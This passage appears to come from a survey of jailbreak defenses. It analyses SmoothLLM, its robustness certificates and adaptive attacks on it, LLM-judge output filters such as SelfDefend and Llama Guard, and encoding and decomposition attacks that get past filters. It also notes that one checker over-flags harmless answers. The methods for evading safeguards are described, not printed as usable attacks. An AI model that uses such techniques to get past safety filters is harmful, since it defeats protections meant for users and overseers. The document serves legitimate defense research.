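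| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 50% | 43% | 25% |

Against GCG, SmoothLLM did about as well as a perplexity filter, which takes much less computation. It did better than the filter against PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary prose, but PAIR still jailbroke Vicuna almost half the time. Robey and colleagues also tested AmpleGCG, a model that generates GCG-like suffixes, and RandomSearch, which makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that help. SmoothLLM reduced the ASR of both to near zero. None of these attacks was adapted to SmoothLLM.

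The paper's main chart is more favorable than the table because it plots the best of the 30 combinations of N and q that Robey and colleagues ran. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's ASR on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29 in the chart and about six in the table. A developer has to choose the settings before an attack arrives, so the table is the better guide.

Even two copies help a good deal, because the attack then succeeds only if both answers are jailbroken. With 10% of the characters swapped, GCG's ASR fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2. Patches worked less well, leaving ASRs of 39.8% on Vicuna and 11% on Llama-2.

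With few copies and 20% of the characters edited, the ASR rose again. The model often replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words, and the judge, which looked only for refusal phrases, counted this reply as a jailbreak. This error made the defense look worse than it was. The replies also show that the model can no longer read the request at this level of noise, and it would have the same trouble with a harmless one.

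### What the noise does to harmless prompts

Robey and colleagues measured utility on three question-answering tests. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, Llama-2 scored 76.7% without a defense. With 5% of the characters edited in patches, it scored 67% with ten copies and 70.3% with twenty. With swaps and two copies, it scored 55.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

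The SmoothLLM paper describes the scores on the other two tests, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, as particularly close to those of the undefended models. But OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the undefended models scored only about 33%. With 5% swaps, both models scored between 22.8% and 24.8%, losing their whole advantage over guessing. On ToxiGen, which tests recognition of toxic statements, the undefended models scored 52% and 53%, so the noise could remove little accuracy above chance.

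To recover the lost quality, Robey and colleagues proposed a variant that treats the prompt as an attack only if all ten answers are jailbroken. Otherwise it returns the model's answer to the original, unedited prompt. This variant matched the undefended model on an instruction-following benchmark. They report that it also kept GCG's ASR at or below 2%, but the rule they describe could not do so. If a GCG suffix fails on most edited copies, the variant does not treat the prompt as an attack, so it returns the model's answer to the intact attack. Either the software differed from the description or the reported rates are wrong.

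The defense also multiplies the number of model calls by N. Latency grows much less because the copies can run in parallel. On Vicuna, a prompt took 3.5 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. Robey and colleagues compare this with the 256,000 queries that GCG needs for one suffix, and conclude that most of the computing burden falls on the attacker. But the attacker may reuse a suffix on other requests, whereas the defender must make the extra calls for every prompt, including harmless ones. At N = 10, a service with 100,000 prompts a day would make 900,000 extra calls.

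### The original certificate

Randomized smoothing began as a defense for image classifiers. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and reports the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the correct label comes up with probability p_A. If an attacker changes the image by a distance d, the correct label still comes up with a probability of at least

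Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the correct label keeps its majority against any change smaller than about 1.16. It does not matter how the attacker found the change. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* derives this known result again as a special case of its own method.

The certificate for SmoothLLM rests on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix **k-unstable** if the jailbreak fails when k or more of its characters change and works when fewer change. Let α be the probability that a single edited copy defeats the attack. The copies are independent and a tie counts as safe, so the defense holds with probability

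Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 10, at least five copies have to defeat the attack. If each does so with probability 0.8, the defense holds 99.4% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, it holds only 15% of the time. More copies help in the first case but hurt in the second, where going from ten copies to twenty lowers the figure from 15% to 5%.

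The value of α depends on how many edits land in the suffix. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, an attack prompt had 168 characters on average, about 96 of them in the suffix. For a prompt of this size and ten copies, their assumption gives the following results with swaps:

| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | α with 5% swapped | Defense holds | α with 10% swapped | Defense holds |
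|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | nearly always | 1.00 | nearly always |
| 5 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.99 | nearly always |
| 8 | 0.01 | almost never | 0.79 | 99% |

The paper's printed formula for α miscounts the ways edits can fall inside the suffix because it uses the number of edited characters where it should use the suffix length. The table uses the correct count.

At 5% swaps, the defense goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure if the suffix can survive a few more changes. The value of k depends on the attacker's suffix, and Robey and colleagues estimated it from suffixes that GCG had optimized without noise, a process that did not favor sturdy suffixes over brittle ones. The image certificate covers all changes up to a certain size, but this one covers only attacks as brittle as the known ones, so an attacker can escape it by finding a sturdier attack.

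### The authors' adaptive attack

Robey and colleagues list resistance to adaptive attacks among the requirements for a good defense, and they tried to attack SmoothLLM themselves. They first argued that GCG cannot attack it adaptively because the vote and the random sampling have no useful derivative, an obstacle Athalye and colleagues had called shattered gradients.

The natural way to adapt an attack to SmoothLLM is to average the attack's loss over many randomly edited copies of the prompt. Robey and colleagues found that the gradients of these copies cannot be added together. A changed character can split a token into several, so the copies have different numbers of tokens and their gradients have different shapes.

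They therefore attacked a substitute, or surrogate, that changes random tokens in the suffix instead of random characters in the prompt:

minimize (1/N) × Σ loss(agreeing opening | request + Zⱼ)

Here Zⱼ is the j-th randomly altered version of the suffix's tokens. This applies Expectation Over Transformation to an imitation of the defense. The resulting suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes against the real SmoothLLM with ten copies.

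The surrogate perturbs the prompt less than SmoothLLM does, which may explain the failure. A GCG suffix has 20 tokens in roughly 96 characters, so swapping 10% of the characters changes about 40% of the tokens. If the surrogate applied the same percentage to tokens, the attack was optimized against much weaker noise. The surrogate also left the request itself intact, whereas SmoothLLM perturbs it too.

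The surrogate was also unnecessary, because a gradient-free attack such as I²-GCG could average its loss over real SmoothLLM copies, even if they differ in token count. In the surrogate test, one attack on an approximation of the defense did not transfer well, which is little evidence about how stronger attacks would do. Robey and colleagues suggested that later attacks should use meaningful text, include randomness in the optimization, or optimize better.

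### Examples chosen to survive the noise

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, took up the first two suggestions. Their attack belongs to the family that Wei and colleagues had studied, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Plain examples had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B. Zheng and colleagues made three changes:

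- They had Mistral-7B, a model with little safety training, write a pool of harmful example answers, and reused this pool against every target.
- They inserted formatting markers from the target model's own chat format into the examples.
- They searched for the best combination of examples. The search replaces one example at random with another from the pool and keeps the change if the target model becomes more likely to begin a harmful answer.

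The search needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. It swaps whole examples, so the attack text stays readable and a perplexity filter did not stop it either.

Zheng and colleagues attacked SmoothLLM with a version of the search that looks for examples that still work after random perturbation. They tested it on Llama-2-7B with all three kinds of edit and with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the characters changed. With eight examples in the prompt, the ASR was at least 80% in every setting. It fell as the noise increased, particularly with fewer examples. They judged the answers with fixed rules and with a language model.

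In Robey and colleagues' tests on the same model, SmoothLLM had reduced GCG's ASR to below 1%. Zheng and colleagues' attack probably still works because it does not depend on any short string. Its eight examples all steer the model toward the same behavior, and a reader can follow each of them despite the typos. In terms of the certificate, the attack has no small k. If the defense uses ten copies and every request is equally hard, an ASR of 80% corresponds to an α of about one third.

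The developer could add more noise, but noise that makes eight long examples unreadable would presumably do the same to a user's letter or program. SmoothLLM works when noise disrupts the attack more than it disrupts ordinary text, and this attack removes most of that difference because it is also readable text.

The chat-format markers are a weak point of the attack, because a service that strips them from the user's text should make this part of the attack less effective. The markers are public for open models, and Zheng and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to extract them from closed models by getting the model to repeat its instructions.

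### I²-GCG against randomized defenses

Chen and colleagues also ran I²-GCG against three randomized defenses. One was SmoothLLM. The other two change tokens at random, either replacing them with other tokens or masking them, and then have a second model repair the damaged text before the protected model reads it. Each token had a 25% chance of being changed. The table gives the share of 50 AdvBench requests that the defended model still refused:

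| Defense | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| Random token replacement | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random token masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |

Chen and colleagues call these figures loose upper bounds, not evidence that the defenses are strong, and give two reasons. The first is that randomness hinders the optimizer. A candidate suffix's loss changes from one random draw to the next, so it is hard to distinguish a better suffix from a luckier draw, and the attack misses suffixes that would work.

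The second reason concerns detectors that classify prompts as harmful or safe. A 20-token suffix can change what a request means, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector should then classify the prompt as safe, so they expect its true robustness to be quite low. This argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a prompt that really asks for a refusal is harmless and an attacker gains nothing by getting it past a detector.

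The few-shot attack by Zheng and colleagues supports the conclusion better than either argument. On Llama-2-7B, SmoothLLM's measured robustness was 68% against I²-GCG but at most 20% against the few-shot attack, which was published earlier. The two tests used different settings and judges, so the gap is only approximate. Still, measured robustness is an upper limit on actual robustness, so the lower figure is closer to the truth.

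Token-level noise also sometimes lowered refusal rates in Chen and colleagues' black-box tests. One of the attacks put five harmful examples in the prompt and took no account of the defense. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts without a defense, 16% with random replacement and 30% with masking. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86% to 73% with replacement and 69% with masking, while Llama-2 kept refusing everything. The noise may have damaged the parts of the prompt that trigger a refusal, much as BPE-dropout did. Some of the drop may also come from the refusal-phrase judge, which counts confused answers as successful attacks.

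### Allowing for attacks that sometimes survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether suffixes really are k-unstable. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, changed a growing number of characters and recorded how often the attack still worked. If the suffixes were k-unstable, the ASR would drop to zero once k characters had changed. Instead it decayed gradually and leveled off above zero, following the curve

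ASR(k) = a × e^(−bk) + c

For GCG attacks on Llama-2 with patches, the fitted values were a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043. The curve gives an ASR of about 0.097 after ten character changes and never falls below 0.043, however many characters change.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is **(k, ε)-unstable** if a copy in which at least k of the suffix's characters have changed still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. The fitted value of 0.097 would justify ε = 0.1 at k = 10. The chance that one copy defeats the attack is then at least

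α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k edits land in the suffix)

and the rest of the calculation is the same binomial sum as before. Setting ε = 0 brings back the original assumption. Their formula also counts correctly the ways in which edits can land in the suffix.

The original certificate has been called overly conservative, but "optimistic" would be more accurate, because it assumes that attacks always fail after k changes, which makes a defense look better than it is.

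In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization wants SmoothLLM on Llama-2 to defend against GCG at least 95% of the time, and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve for swaps falls below 0.05 at six changed characters. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of the characters swapped, they recommend ten copies. But by their formula, α is at least 0.93, and two copies would already succeed 99.5% of the time.

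That figure is suspiciously good because of how they estimate ε. Their definition applies to each suffix separately, but they fit the curve to the average over many attacks. Suppose the average ASR after k changes is 10%. If every attack succeeds on one copy in ten, then with ten copies the attacker gets a majority, and the defense fails, about once in 7,000 attempts. But if one suffix in ten succeeds on every copy and the other nine always fail, the average is the same, yet the defense fails 10% of the time and extra copies don't help. An attacker who finds one of these suffixes can also reuse it.

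Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defense. They acknowledge that the fitted values may not carry over to other models and attacks, that they tested only models with seven billion parameters, and that edits may not act independently when an attack depends on its linguistic structure. PAIR's success rate generally decayed more slowly than GCG's and leveled off at a higher value, so a certificate for the same defense needs a larger k or a larger ε against PAIR. Both certificates therefore describe SmoothLLM's performance against attacks that have already been measured.

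### Certificates that hold for any attack

Chen and colleagues return to the kind of guarantee that image classifiers have, which covers every attack up to a certain size. They certify a safety detector that reads the prompt, and not the model's answer. The detector f gives a number near 1 for a harmful prompt and near 0 for a harmless one. The smoothed detector averages f over random alterations of the prompt x:

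g(x) = E[f(z)], where z is a randomly altered copy of x

The system treats a prompt as harmful if g(x) reaches a threshold τ. The attacker may change up to d tokens, and the certificate bounds how far this can lower g.

The defender can estimate p_A = g(x) for the original prompt, but does not know how f behaves on every possible altered copy. Chen and colleagues therefore assume the worst detector that would produce the same p_A, which recognizes harm mainly in copies that the attacker's version of the prompt rarely produces. Finding this detector is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items that each have a weight and a value. Here the items are the possible altered texts. Each text's weight is the probability that the original prompt produces it, and its value is the probability that the attacker's prompt does. Choosing the texts with the least value for their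 weight first, until the total weight reaches p_A, keeps the total value as low as possible.

With random masking, where each token has a probability β of being masked, the answer is short:

g(attacked prompt) ≥ p_A − (1 − βᵈ)

With probability βᵈ, the noise masks all d tokens that the attacker changed, which makes the attacked prompt indistinguishable from the original. The certificate's guarantee rests only on these cases. If β is 0.1 and the detector is perfect on the original prompt (p_A = 1), the guaranteed value of g is 0.01 after two changed tokens and 0.0001 after four.

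Because these values are so small, Chen and colleagues set the threshold at τ = 0.000046. If the detector gives only yes-or-no answers, the system flags a prompt when the detector judges about one in 22,000 altered copies harmful. Even a perfect detector can then certify at most four tokens with masking at β = 0.1 and seven at β = 0.25, since one more token would push the guaranteed value below the threshold.

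On 50 AdvBench requests, a detector built on GPT-4o with random token replacement had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens, so its guarantee covered, on average, changes to about two tokens anywhere in the prompt. With SmoothLLM's edits, the average radius on GPT-4o was 3.84 characters.

Chen and colleagues got larger radii in a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. The defender adds 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of the prompt and applies the noise to everything except the first ten tokens of the request. With β = 0.25, a detector built on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens with random replacement, 6.57 tokens with masking, and 5.26 characters with SmoothLLM's edits. These figures count substitutions within the noisy region, so they do not show that the detector can withstand an added suffix of six tokens.

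The standard GCG suffix has 20 tokens, about three times the larger radius and ten times the smaller one. PAIR rewrites the whole request, and Zheng and colleagues' attack adds eight worked examples. In a 300-token user message, the guarantee of 2.02 covers changes to less than 1% of the tokens.

The certified system would also be very hard to deploy. Chen and colleagues drew a million altered copies of every prompt to estimate p_A. SmoothLLM normally uses ten or twenty, which would almost never reveal an event that occurs once in 22,000 draws. When Chen and colleagues recalculated a sample of their results with the threshold raised to 0.1, the average radius fell to zero. They chose the low threshold by testing harmless prompts from MT-Bench, and they caution that this does not establish the detector's false alarm rate on other harmless text.

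The certified radius is small partly because the requests are short. If changing two words turns a request for a weapon into a request for a garden shed, a detector should change its verdict, and no sensible certificate would cover that change. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens they could change in each request before the harmful meaning might disappear. The average was 2.12, so a radius of 2.02 is nearly as large as it should be for these requests. This limit is their own estimate, and it applies only as long as the detector agrees with human judgment.

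For longer prompts, the certificate falls well short of that limit. Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times in the same prompt, which raised their estimate of the meaningful limit to 14.6 tokens. With masking on Llama-3-8B, the certified radius rose only to 3.88 at β = 0.1 and 6.84 at β = 0.25, close to the formula's ceilings of four and seven for any detector. More noise raises the ceiling but also hides more of the request from the detector. At β = 1 in the suffix setting, the certified radius becomes infinite because only the ten tokens that the noise never changes reach the detector.

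## Self-examination and language-model judges as output filters

SmoothLLM has a judge label the model's answers, but uses the labels only to take a vote. A simpler defense asks a language model whether a text is harmful and withholds the protected model's answer if the reply is yes. The checker can be a different model or a second copy of the protected model, which is why the defense is called self-examination. Researchers also use similar judges to score experiments.

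Published designs differ in what the checker reads and when it reads it:

| Design | What the checker reads | When | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Self Defense | The finished answer | After the model has answered | An ordinary chat model, asked a plain question |
| SelfDefend | The user's request | While the model is answering | A copy of the protected model, or a small fine-tuned one |
| Llama Guard | The request, the answer or both | Before or after the answer | A Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe |

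Constitutional classifiers and small detectors for prompt injection are, like Llama Guard, models trained for the purpose.

### A plain question about the finished answer

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) insert the model's answer into a fixed prompt that asks a checker model whether the text contains harmful content. The checker replies yes or no and never receives the user's prompt. The method needs no training and no access to the model's parameters.

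The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B. The harmful answers came from slightly modified AdvBench requests. GPT-3.5 complied when a request had a fictional or hypothetical setting, and Llama 2 complied when it had to continue a sentence that already contained an agreement to help. Llama 2's continuations were not always harmful, so the researchers picked explicitly harmful ones by hand.

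Each model then checked its own answers and the other model's. In each cell, the first figure is for a question placed before the text and the second for a question placed after it:

| Checker | Source of the answers | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
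| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% | 77% / 94.6% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% | 60% / 81.8% |

Putting the question about harm before or after the text made little difference for GPT-3.5, but it greatly affected how often Llama 2 flagged harmless text. Phute and colleagues explain that Llama 2 becomes overly cautious if it is told to look for harm before reading the text. It even flagged an answer about opening a spreadsheet. With the question at the end, Llama 2 still flagged more than a third of GPT-3.5's harmless answers, which is too many for a public service.

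The accuracy of 94.6% cannot come from exactly 100 texts, so the count probably leaves some out. Llama 2 sometimes ignored the yes-or-no format, and the researchers sorted its replies by hand.

The researchers conclude that the check reduces the attack success rate to "virtually 0", but no attacker in the study knew about the check. The harmful answers were all generated in advance, so the test measures how well a model recognizes openly harmful text. They tried to include GCG, but their optimization was unstable and produced no working suffixes. The sample of 50 harmful texts per model is also small.

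### Checking the request while the model answers

An output check makes the user wait because the checker needs an answer to judge. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this delay by sending the request to two models at once. One answers it as usual, and the system holds back the answer while the other looks for harm in the request. If the second model finds none, it replies "No" and the system releases the answer. This reply is short, so for harmless requests the check usually finishes before the answer does.

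The checker gets one of two instructions. The direct instruction is to quote the part of the request that violates the checker's safety policies. The intent instruction is to summarize what the user really wants and then judge the summary, which should help when a request hides its purpose.

The researchers tested ten kinds of attack. With GPT-4 in both roles and the direct instruction, the average ASR fell from about 32% to 5%. With GPT-3.5 in both roles and the intent instruction, it fell from 66% to 24%. The direct instruction barely helped GPT-3.5, whose check missed 96% of AutoDAN's prompts. So a model is not always better at recognizing an attack than at refusing it.

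They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a cheaper checker, using GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 prompts. They report that it beat seven other defenses in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and protected model, with a mean delay below 0.1 seconds. GPT-3.5 answered 97.7% of 805 ordinary instructions without the checker, 94.8% with the direct version and 97.5% with the intent version.

The figure of 55 out of 60 overstates SelfDefend's performance because its rates include the protected model's own refusals, while the rates for Llama Guard and the perplexity filter count only what the filter missed. Used alone as a checker, the fine-tuned model missed 22% of attack prompts on average with the direct instruction and 18% with the intent instruction. Llama Guard 3, the newest of the three versions tested, missed 26%.

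### SelfDefend's adaptive tests

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested adaptive attacks in three ways. In one test, three black-box attacks got feedback from the complete system. The table compares this with attacks on undefended GPT-3.5 in which the researchers added SelfDefend afterwards:

| Attack | Direct version, added afterwards | Direct version, attacked as a whole | Intent version, added afterwards | Intent version, attacked as a whole |
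|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7% | 22% | 12% | 25% |
| TAP | 17% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates handwritten templates | 3% | 17% | 3% | 14% |

Feedback clearly helped PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer, though SelfDefend still stopped at least three quarters of the attacks. The researchers also tested the Llama Guard models as checkers in the same system. Averaged over four protected models and the three attacks, the attack success rate was 17% with the direct version, 16% with the intent version and 20% with Llama Guard 3. These differences are small for samples of about 100 requests.

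Another test, with Llama-2-7B as the protected model, aimed different parts of one prompt at the two models. With the direct version, 43% of the GCG prompts jailbroke the protected model and 32% got past the complete system. With the intent version, 47% jailbroke the protected model and 4% got past the complete system. A stronger attack was possible in principle, because the test optimized the parts separately, whereas I²-GCG scores every candidate on the whole system.

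The last test attacked each checker on its own and counted how often it cleared a harmful request:

| Checker | GCG, with access to the checker's parameters | RLbreaker, a black-box search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100% | 74% |
| LLM Self Defense | 99% | 82% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 8% | 0% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 9% | 0% |

The researchers infer that their own models are more robust than existing guardrails, but the two GCG results for the direct version are hard to reconcile. If 32% of prompts got past the complete system in the previous test, the checker must have cleared at least 32% of them, yet it cleared only 8% in the test aimed at the checker alone. An attacker could therefore do much better than 8%.

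The target for the intent version may also have been unnecessarily hard. GCG had to make the checker describe the harmful request correctly and then judge it harmless, which is contradictory.

### Two models and one input

The main argument for a checker is that one input must now defeat two models. The chance of success is

P(success) = P(model complies) × P(checker misses the harm, given that the model complied)

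Adding a checker can't raise the attack success rate on a fixed set of attack prompts, but it helps less if the checker and the target model fail on the same prompts.

The SelfDefend results allow a rough test of whether the checker and the model fail independently. PAIR's prompts got GPT-4 to answer 33% of requests, and GPT-4 as a direct checker missed 11% of the prompts. If these failures were independent, about 4% would get past both. The measured rate was 10%, so nearly every prompt the checker missed also worked on the model. With TAP the rates were 31% and 10%, and 8% got past both instead of the expected 3%.

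Using a different model as the checker did not solve the problem. The fine-tuned Llama checker missed 17% of PAIR's prompts aimed at GPT-4, and 15% got past both GPT-4 and the checker. This may be because PAIR sometimes softens a request until it is no longer clearly harmful, so neither model rejects it. The experiment's judge checked for refusal phrases, so it would count a harmless answer to such a request as a success.

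The two-model argument is therefore sound, but the protection is weaker than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. The argument also leaves out repeated attempts, which favor the attacker unless the service bans users after a few flagged answers.

### Reading the result instead of the disguise

Another argument applies only to checks on the answer. A suffix, persona or cover story may disguise a request, but the answer has to contain what the attacker wants, so the checker can ignore the disguise and read the answer. The back-translation defense rests on the same idea.

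The LLM Self Defense results fit this argument. The checkers caught at least 96% of the harmful answers that fictional settings drew from GPT-3.5. But harmful answers are not always easy to recognize. In the *Logit-Gap Steering* experiments, Llama Guard 3 blocked only about half of the answers that optimized suffixes produced, though some of the answers it let through may have been harmless.

The attacker's influence on the answer also matters more than the argument assumes. The same instruction that gets the model to comply can specify the form of the answer. A more capable model follows such instructions more precisely, which gives the attacker more control over what the checker reads.

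In the table above, the attackers of Llama Guard and LLM Self Defense wrote the checker's input themselves. An attacker facing an output check would instead need to get the protected model to write text that fools the checker. That extra step should lower the success rate, but it is feasible. In the paraphrasing tests, an attacker got a language model to repeat an attack string unchanged. The 99% and 100% rates show that these checkers can be attacked, but they do not measure how often an attack on a full output filter would work.

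### Answers the checker cannot read

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of an answer if the user can have the model encode it. Their proof assumes that if an answer x is forbidden, any reversible encoding g(x) is also forbidden for a user who knows how to decode it, and that the model can apply any encoding the user describes.

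Suppose a filter forbids an answer y and allows an answer z. Some reversible encoding turns y into z, and a user who knows this encoding can read y from z. The filter must therefore forbid z too, which contradicts the assumption. Since the filter cannot determine which encoding the user has in mind, it has to forbid everything or allow everything.

The proof is valid, but it covers encodings that are useless in practice, because a user who has an encoding made to turn y into z must already know y. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know the forbidden answer in advance and would rely on a general cipher. Most ciphers produce text that looks scrambled, so a developer could withhold any answer the checker can't read. This would also block legitimate encoded text, which may be acceptable for a customer-service bot but not for a programming assistant.

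The result also covers only filters that read the answer alone, as LLM Self Defense does. The revised paper, *Position* (2024), states that the result does not apply to filters that also read the prompt, where the encoding instructions would be visible. It gives a practical example in which GPT-4-turbo produced unsafe answers in encrypted form and other models did not recognize them as harmful, but one example is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

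For answers that contain computer code, Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior is permitted. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, and the researchers note that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably. Virus scanners face the same theoretical limit and still catch a lot of malware.

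A checker can also fail without any cipher if the text is in a language that the protected model understands better than the checker does. SelfDefend fine-tuned its checkers only on English prompts. On 315 harmful requests in Bengali, the direct version missed 71% to 75% and the intent version missed 57% to 60%. These checkers read requests, but one that reads answers would presumably have similar trouble with a language it knows poorly.

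Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, extend the theoretical limits to filters that read both the prompt and the answer. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. Assuming secure time-lock puzzles exist, they prove that for every language model M there is another model M′, about as fast, that gives harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from M's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

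The theorem is a weaker guide to practice than its wording suggests. M′ is built to deceive, unlike an ordinary model that a user has jailbroken. The definition of harm is constructed along with M′, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that definition. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to construct when harm is easy to recognize. Their result therefore matters most for subtle harm, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, and hardly at all for plainly written instructions for a crime.

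Ball and colleagues' separate theorem on prompt filters assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. The adversarial prompt hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the protected model, like GPT-4 in SelfDefend, but they object that such a filter would itself need to be aligned.

### Harmful knowledge in harmless pieces

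The 2023 paper also describes an attack in which a user, without disguising anything, asks for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and puts them together. For example, each function in a piece of ransomware can have ordinary uses, so there is no reason to filter any of them out.

In the extreme case, a filter allows only two different answers. The user agrees with the model that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 questions. This attack needs a model that follows instructions precisely and a service that lets thousands of odd requests through, so it mainly illustrates why no output filter that allows more than one answer can guarantee that nothing leaks.

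The ordinary version has a more realistic weakness, which is that the attacker must know how to divide the task and reassemble the pieces. In the extreme case, a model that supplies only the letters of the alphabet does not help the attacker, who would already need to know the answer to arrange them.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a modest attacker could gain from a filtered model. The researchers took multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry from WMDP, a proxy benchmark for hazardous knowledge, and kept only those that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 also filtered a larger model's inputs and outputs. The attacker, a small open model, asked the larger model related questions that looked harmless and used the replies to answer the original question.

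They scored each attack by how much more probability the small model assigned to the correct option afterwards:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With natural logarithms, going from 25%, the level of guessing among four options, to 80% gives a leakage of 0.93. The table compares splitting the question with an adapted version of PAIR, which tries to get a direct answer:

| Attacking model | Attack | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
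|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Splitting | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Splitting | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Each attack typically took six exchanges, so the filter flagged few of them. Splitting leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant for Mistral in chemistry. Choosing the right option on a test requires much less than carrying out a dangerous procedure, and the benchmark does not measure the additional skills needed.

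This is the strongest argument against output checks because even a perfect judge of single answers would let the pieces through. Output checks can still stop a novice who needs the complete answer at once and could not assemble it from the pieces.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues propose limiting total leakage by randomly withholding answers, more often when an answer could reveal more. They prove that any defense with such a limit also makes the model less useful to harmless users, because the same facts serve harmless and harmful purposes. The 2023 paper recommends tools from computer security, such as access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring could link the questions if they all came from one account, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts or several companies' models.

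## The 2025 reassessment of twelve defenses

Most of the re-tests described so far dealt with one kind of defense, and each used its own attacker and judge. The re-test of RPO came from a larger study by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defenses. Nine of these protect a finished model during use, and the other three retrain it.

Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere released the paper in October 2025, and the figures below come from that version. The paper is also listed among those for the USENIX Security Symposium, which the call for papers scheduled for August 12–14, 2026, in Baltimore.

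### Four steps in a loop

Nasr and colleagues do not claim to have invented a new attack. They argue that many successful attacks on language models already repeat the same four steps, and that existing methods can break current defenses if the attacker adapts them with care:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate texts.
2. Score: he runs them on the defended system and measures how close each came to the goal.
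3. Select: he keeps the most promising ones.
4. Update: he uses the results to change how he writes the next batch.

An algorithm, a language model or a person can run this loop. The study used four forms of it:

| Form | What proposes the texts | Feedback | Budget | Defenses attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | GCG | The protected model's loss | GCG as first published | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that training adjusts along the way | A score designed for each defense | 32 sessions of five rounds per target | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
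| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown earlier attempts | The system's output and a grade from 1 to 10 | Up to 800 queries per scenario | The eight defenses tested on AI agents |
| People | Competitors on a website | The agent's reasoning and actions, and a verdict | Over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes | The same eight, according to the paper's summary |

The researchers ran only the attacks they expected to work best on each defense. These results are enough to refute a claim of robustness, but not to rank the defenses.

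The researchers used gradients only against RPO. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts. At each step it picks some of them, partly at random and partly from the best, and gives them to Gemini 2.5 Pro along with their scores and the attacked system's responses. Gemini then writes eight new versions. After the system has run them, another model comments on the results and grades each one, so that the search can distinguish near misses from other failures. The search also sorts the pool by length and diversity and keeps only the best texts in each category, so that one early success does not displace all the other approaches. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler algorithm, and do not think the choice makes much difference.

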